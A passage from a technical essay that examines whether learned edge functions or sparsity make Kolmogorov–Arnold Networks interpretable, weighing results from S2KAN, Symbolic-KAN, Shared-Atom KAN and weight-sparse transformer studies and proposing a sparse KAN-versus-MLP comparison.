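Such mixing can even lower the penalty. Suppose a [2,2,1] KAN computes x + y, where x and y are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. It can keep x and y on separate hidden nodes and add them at the output, or it can add them at one hidden node and leave the other unused. With straight edges of slope 1, the first layer adds the same amount to the penalty either way, an L1 term of 1 and an entropy of 0.69. In the second layer, the separated version uses two edges, which add another 1.69. The mixed version uses one edge, which adds 0.67, because the average absolute value of x + y is two thirds and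 a single edge has zero entropy. A proponent could reply that x + y is the only feature this task requires, but merging the inputs lowers the penalty here whatever they represent.

In their accuracy tests on 15 special functions from mathematics and physics, Liu and colleagues tested KANs with and without pruning but did not prune the MLPs, which had fixed widths of 5 or 100.

### A dictionary of functions on every edge

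Splines can settle into shapes that no simple formula fits. Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, therefore make simple functions available during training. In their network, S2KAN, each edge can combine functions such as x and sin x, polynomial and Fourier terms, and an ordinary spline with its SiLU base. A gate switches each term on or off, and an edge disappears when all its gates close. Training minimises

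½ ln(MSE) + β · k · ln(n) / (2n)

where MSE is the mean squared error, n the number of training examples, k the expected number of parameters still switched on, and β the strength of the penalty. A simple function counts as one parameter, while a spline in the standard KAN counts as 15. On their concrete data, with 659 training examples and β = 1, a spline has to reduce the squared error by about 14 percent to be worth its cost. A simple function has to reduce it by only 1 percent.

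The task with the concrete data is to predict a sample's compressive strength from its composition and age. Bagrow and Bongard also used data on aircraft-wing noise, power-plant output and the temperatures at which materials become superconducting. The table gives medians over 30 training runs.

| Data set | Edges, standard KAN | Edges, S2KAN | R², standard KAN | R², S2KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
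| Wing noise | 30 | 26 | 0.911 | 0.912 |
| Concrete | 448 | 61 | 0.915 | 0.894 |
| Power plant | 25 | 16 | 0.932 | 0.937 |
| Superconductors | 30 | 16 | 0.696 | 0.682 |

On the concrete data, S2KAN removed 86 percent of the edges, and its typical error rose from 4.90 to 5.27 megapascals. The standard KAN had no sparsity penalty, so it kept every edge.

The concrete network has 32 hidden nodes, and a node needs at least one edge in and one edge out to have any effect. The 61 edges could therefore connect 30 nodes with about one input each, which could not mix inputs whatever their curves looked like. They could also connect ten nodes with about five inputs each, which could be much more polysemantic. The number of edges alone is not enough to tell which case applies.

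### Sparse splines without the dictionary

A set of control experiments by Bagrow and Bongard comes closest to separating the effects of edge functions and sparsity. They trained one version of S2KAN with only splines and another with everything except splines, using the same gates and penalty strength for both. They measured symbolic fidelity, the share of active edges that a short formula fits closely. In the figures below, an edge counts as closely fitted if up to three simple functions together explain at least 99 percent of the variance in its curve.

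| Data set | Standard KAN, no penalty | Sparse, splines only | Sparse, full dictionary | Sparse, no splines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing noise | 59.6% | 50.0% | 91.3% | 96.0% |
| Concrete | 83.2% | 75.0% | 94.4% | 94.3% |
| Power plant | 74.5% | 63.3% | 92.9% | 93.8% |
| Superconductors | 33.9% | 16.7% | 65.9% | 71.4% |

On all four data sets, a smaller share of the curves matched a short formula in the sparse spline network than in the KAN without a penalty, perhaps because each remaining edge had to do more of the computation. The dictionary raised the share considerably, and the networks without any splines did about as well as those with the full dictionary. In these experiments, sparsity reduced the number of curves, and the restricted choice of functions made them readable. The spline's flexibility improved accuracy on two of the data sets but not readability.

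The spline-only version was at a disadvantage, however, because the penalty increases with the number of parameters and so removes far more spline edges than simple ones. On the concrete data, its effective parameter count was 64, or only about four splines, and its error rose to 7.37 megapascals. A fairer test would compare the versions at the same number of edges. The fidelity score also favours the dictionary, as Bagrow and Bongard acknowledge, because it tests for functions like those available in training.

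Another experiment trained KANs on sin(x)/x, using a node that multiplies two edge outputs. The standard KAN fitted the data accurately in all five runs, but none of its ten learned curves resembled a sine or 1/x. When S2KAN was trained without 1/x in its dictionary, three of five runs produced a pure sine on one edge and a spline that matched 1/x almost exactly on the other. A spline can therefore learn a readable function when something else determines the rest of the decomposition, but an accurate KAN may split a function into parts that mean little by themselves.

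All these results concern the shapes of curves, not what the nodes represent.

### Removing edges and removing layers

Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, kept ordinary spline edges and varied how the network shrinks. They tested every combination of three additions: gates that remove edges, connections that let later layers use earlier values directly, and exit gates that select which layer produces the output, so that the network can discard unneeded layers.

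A network deliberately given one layer too many was trained on the function sin(x + y²). Without edge gates, it fitted the data fairly well, but none of its curves resembled a part of the formula. With edge gates, the first layer learned x and y², but the sine remained spread over two layers. When the depth was also learned, the network could represent the sine on a single edge.

Edge gates alone reduced accuracy on all ten formulas in a standard benchmark. Bagrow and Bongard combined each version's error, number of edges and depth into one score, with 1 for the best version on each task. Edge gates alone averaged 0.12, exit gates alone 0.72, and the two together 0.98.

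On the concrete data, a network with all three additions had slightly lower error than a standard KAN (4.87 against 4.91 megapascals) and used 64 edges instead of 351. The penalty here counted each spline edge as one unit, however many coefficients it had. Sparse splines can therefore be accurate on this task. This suggests that the spline-only version of S2KAN did badly mainly because its penalty left it so few edges.

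All eight versions in this study are KANs with the same kind of edge function, so the differences between them come from connections and depth. The sine example is good evidence that learned edge functions are not sufficient to make a network's parts readable. It doesn't test whether they are necessary, because no version replaces them with weights and a fixed activation.

### Variants that move the functions off the edges

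Symbolic-KAN, from Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic—KAN*, goes further and stops giving each connection its own function. Each unit first forms a weighted sum of all the values from the previous layer, s = w · h + b, and then applies functions from a library that includes powers, sines and exponentials. During training, gates narrow each unit down to one weighted sum and one function f, so that it computes

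A · f(γs + β) + B

This is an MLP neuron with an activation chosen from a list, plus extra scaling. For the target x², two of four units remained, one computing a straight line and the other a square. The relative error was about 0.00001. For sin(3x)/(1 + x²) + 0.4 cos(5x), all six units remained and the error was 0.8 percent. The selected functions included a sine, a cosine and 1/(1 + x²), which all appear in the target, but also a square and two more sines.

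Symbolic-KAN is therefore some evidence that a network can produce formulas by selecting functions, without a separate function on every edge. It does little to prevent polysemantic units, because each weighted sum that the gates choose among can still include every unit in the previous layer. A unit could apply a single readable sine to a mixture of "cat" and "car". The two test functions have only one input, so they cannot reveal this kind of mixing.

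Faroughi and colleagues are also sceptical of ordinary KANs. They write that the full formula of a deep KAN can be "as opaque as that of a standard MLP".

Shared-Atom KAN, from Wadhwa and colleagues, builds the function on every edge from one learned dictionary of curves, called atoms. Each edge combines a few atoms, and the network performs better than a standard KAN on structured tasks with 25 to 30 percent fewer parameters. Someone who has studied the atoms has fewer new shapes to learn when interpreting the edges. But this sparsity only limits how many atoms each edge uses, so a node can still receive an edge from every input.

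### Transformers with sparse weights

One can test what sparsity does without edge functions by training an ordinary network with few connections. Researchers at OpenAI did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by training transformers with most weights forced to zero. For each of several simple tasks, they then pruned each model to a minimal circuit, the smallest set of units and connections that still performs the task.

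On average across the tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with comparable pretraining loss. To check that the sparse models depended on these circuits, the researchers removed only the circuits' units, which severely impaired performance. Sparser weights also led to sparser activations in the residual stream.

This is strong evidence that sparsity by itself makes a network's computations easier to locate, but less direct evidence about polysemanticity. A unit in a small circuit for one task may also belong to circuits for unrelated tasks, and the removal test would show this only if the researchers also measured performance on those tasks.

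*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights, the closest counterpart in an ordinary network to the edges of a KAN. It applies the same tests to a sparse transformer trained on code, a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense language model. A "substantial fraction" of the nonzero weights were individually interpretable in the sparse models but not in the dense ones. The paper also counts the zeros as trivially interpretable, so its claim about the nonzero weights is more informative. The two story models are the better comparison because Pythia differs from the sparse models in more than sparsity.

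A person can therefore sometimes explain a connection that has only a single numerical weight, provided the network has few such connections. This weakens the argument that connections need learned curves to be interpretable.

### Whether curves make sparsity cheaper

If sparse MLPs are as readable as sparse KANs at the same loss, the learned edge functions add little to readability. Proponents of KANs can reasonably reply that sparsity usually lowers accuracy and that learned edge functions might make the drop smaller.

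In the earlier example of x², a KAN needs one edge, while the MLP's ten ReLU units need 20 connections. The difference is smaller when measured in parameters. A cubic spline edge with five grid intervals has ten parameters, and the MLP has about 30, including its biases. Counting only connections therefore overstates the advantage of KANs, because each of their connections contains more to inspect. Having fewer connections also might not affect polysemanticity, since all ten ReLU units respond only to x.

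Experiments on language models have not yet clearly shown such a saving. Alves and Vicente found no consistent benchmark advantage for KANs over strong MLP baselines. But they compared models with roughly equal parameter counts, so their results don't show whether a KAN could perform as well with fewer connections.

The existing experiments compare sparse KANs with denser KANs, or sparse transformers with dense ones, but none compares a sparse KAN with an equally sparse MLP on the same task. Such a test would train both at several penalty strengths, plot the loss against the number of connections and parameters, and count the features per node in networks with equal loss.

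The last step is necessary because the same penalty can affect mixing differently in the two architectures. Suppose a network has to carry two yes/no features, a and b, to separate destinations. With one node for each feature, either architecture needs four connections, two in and two out. A KAN can also store both features in a single node as 2a + b, still with four connections, because each outgoing curve can decode one of the features. An MLP needs ten connections for the same code: two into the node, three to the units that decode it, and five from those units to the destinations. A penalty on the number of connections therefore discourages range coding in an MLP but not in a KAN, and a penalty that also counted nodes would favour it in the KAN.
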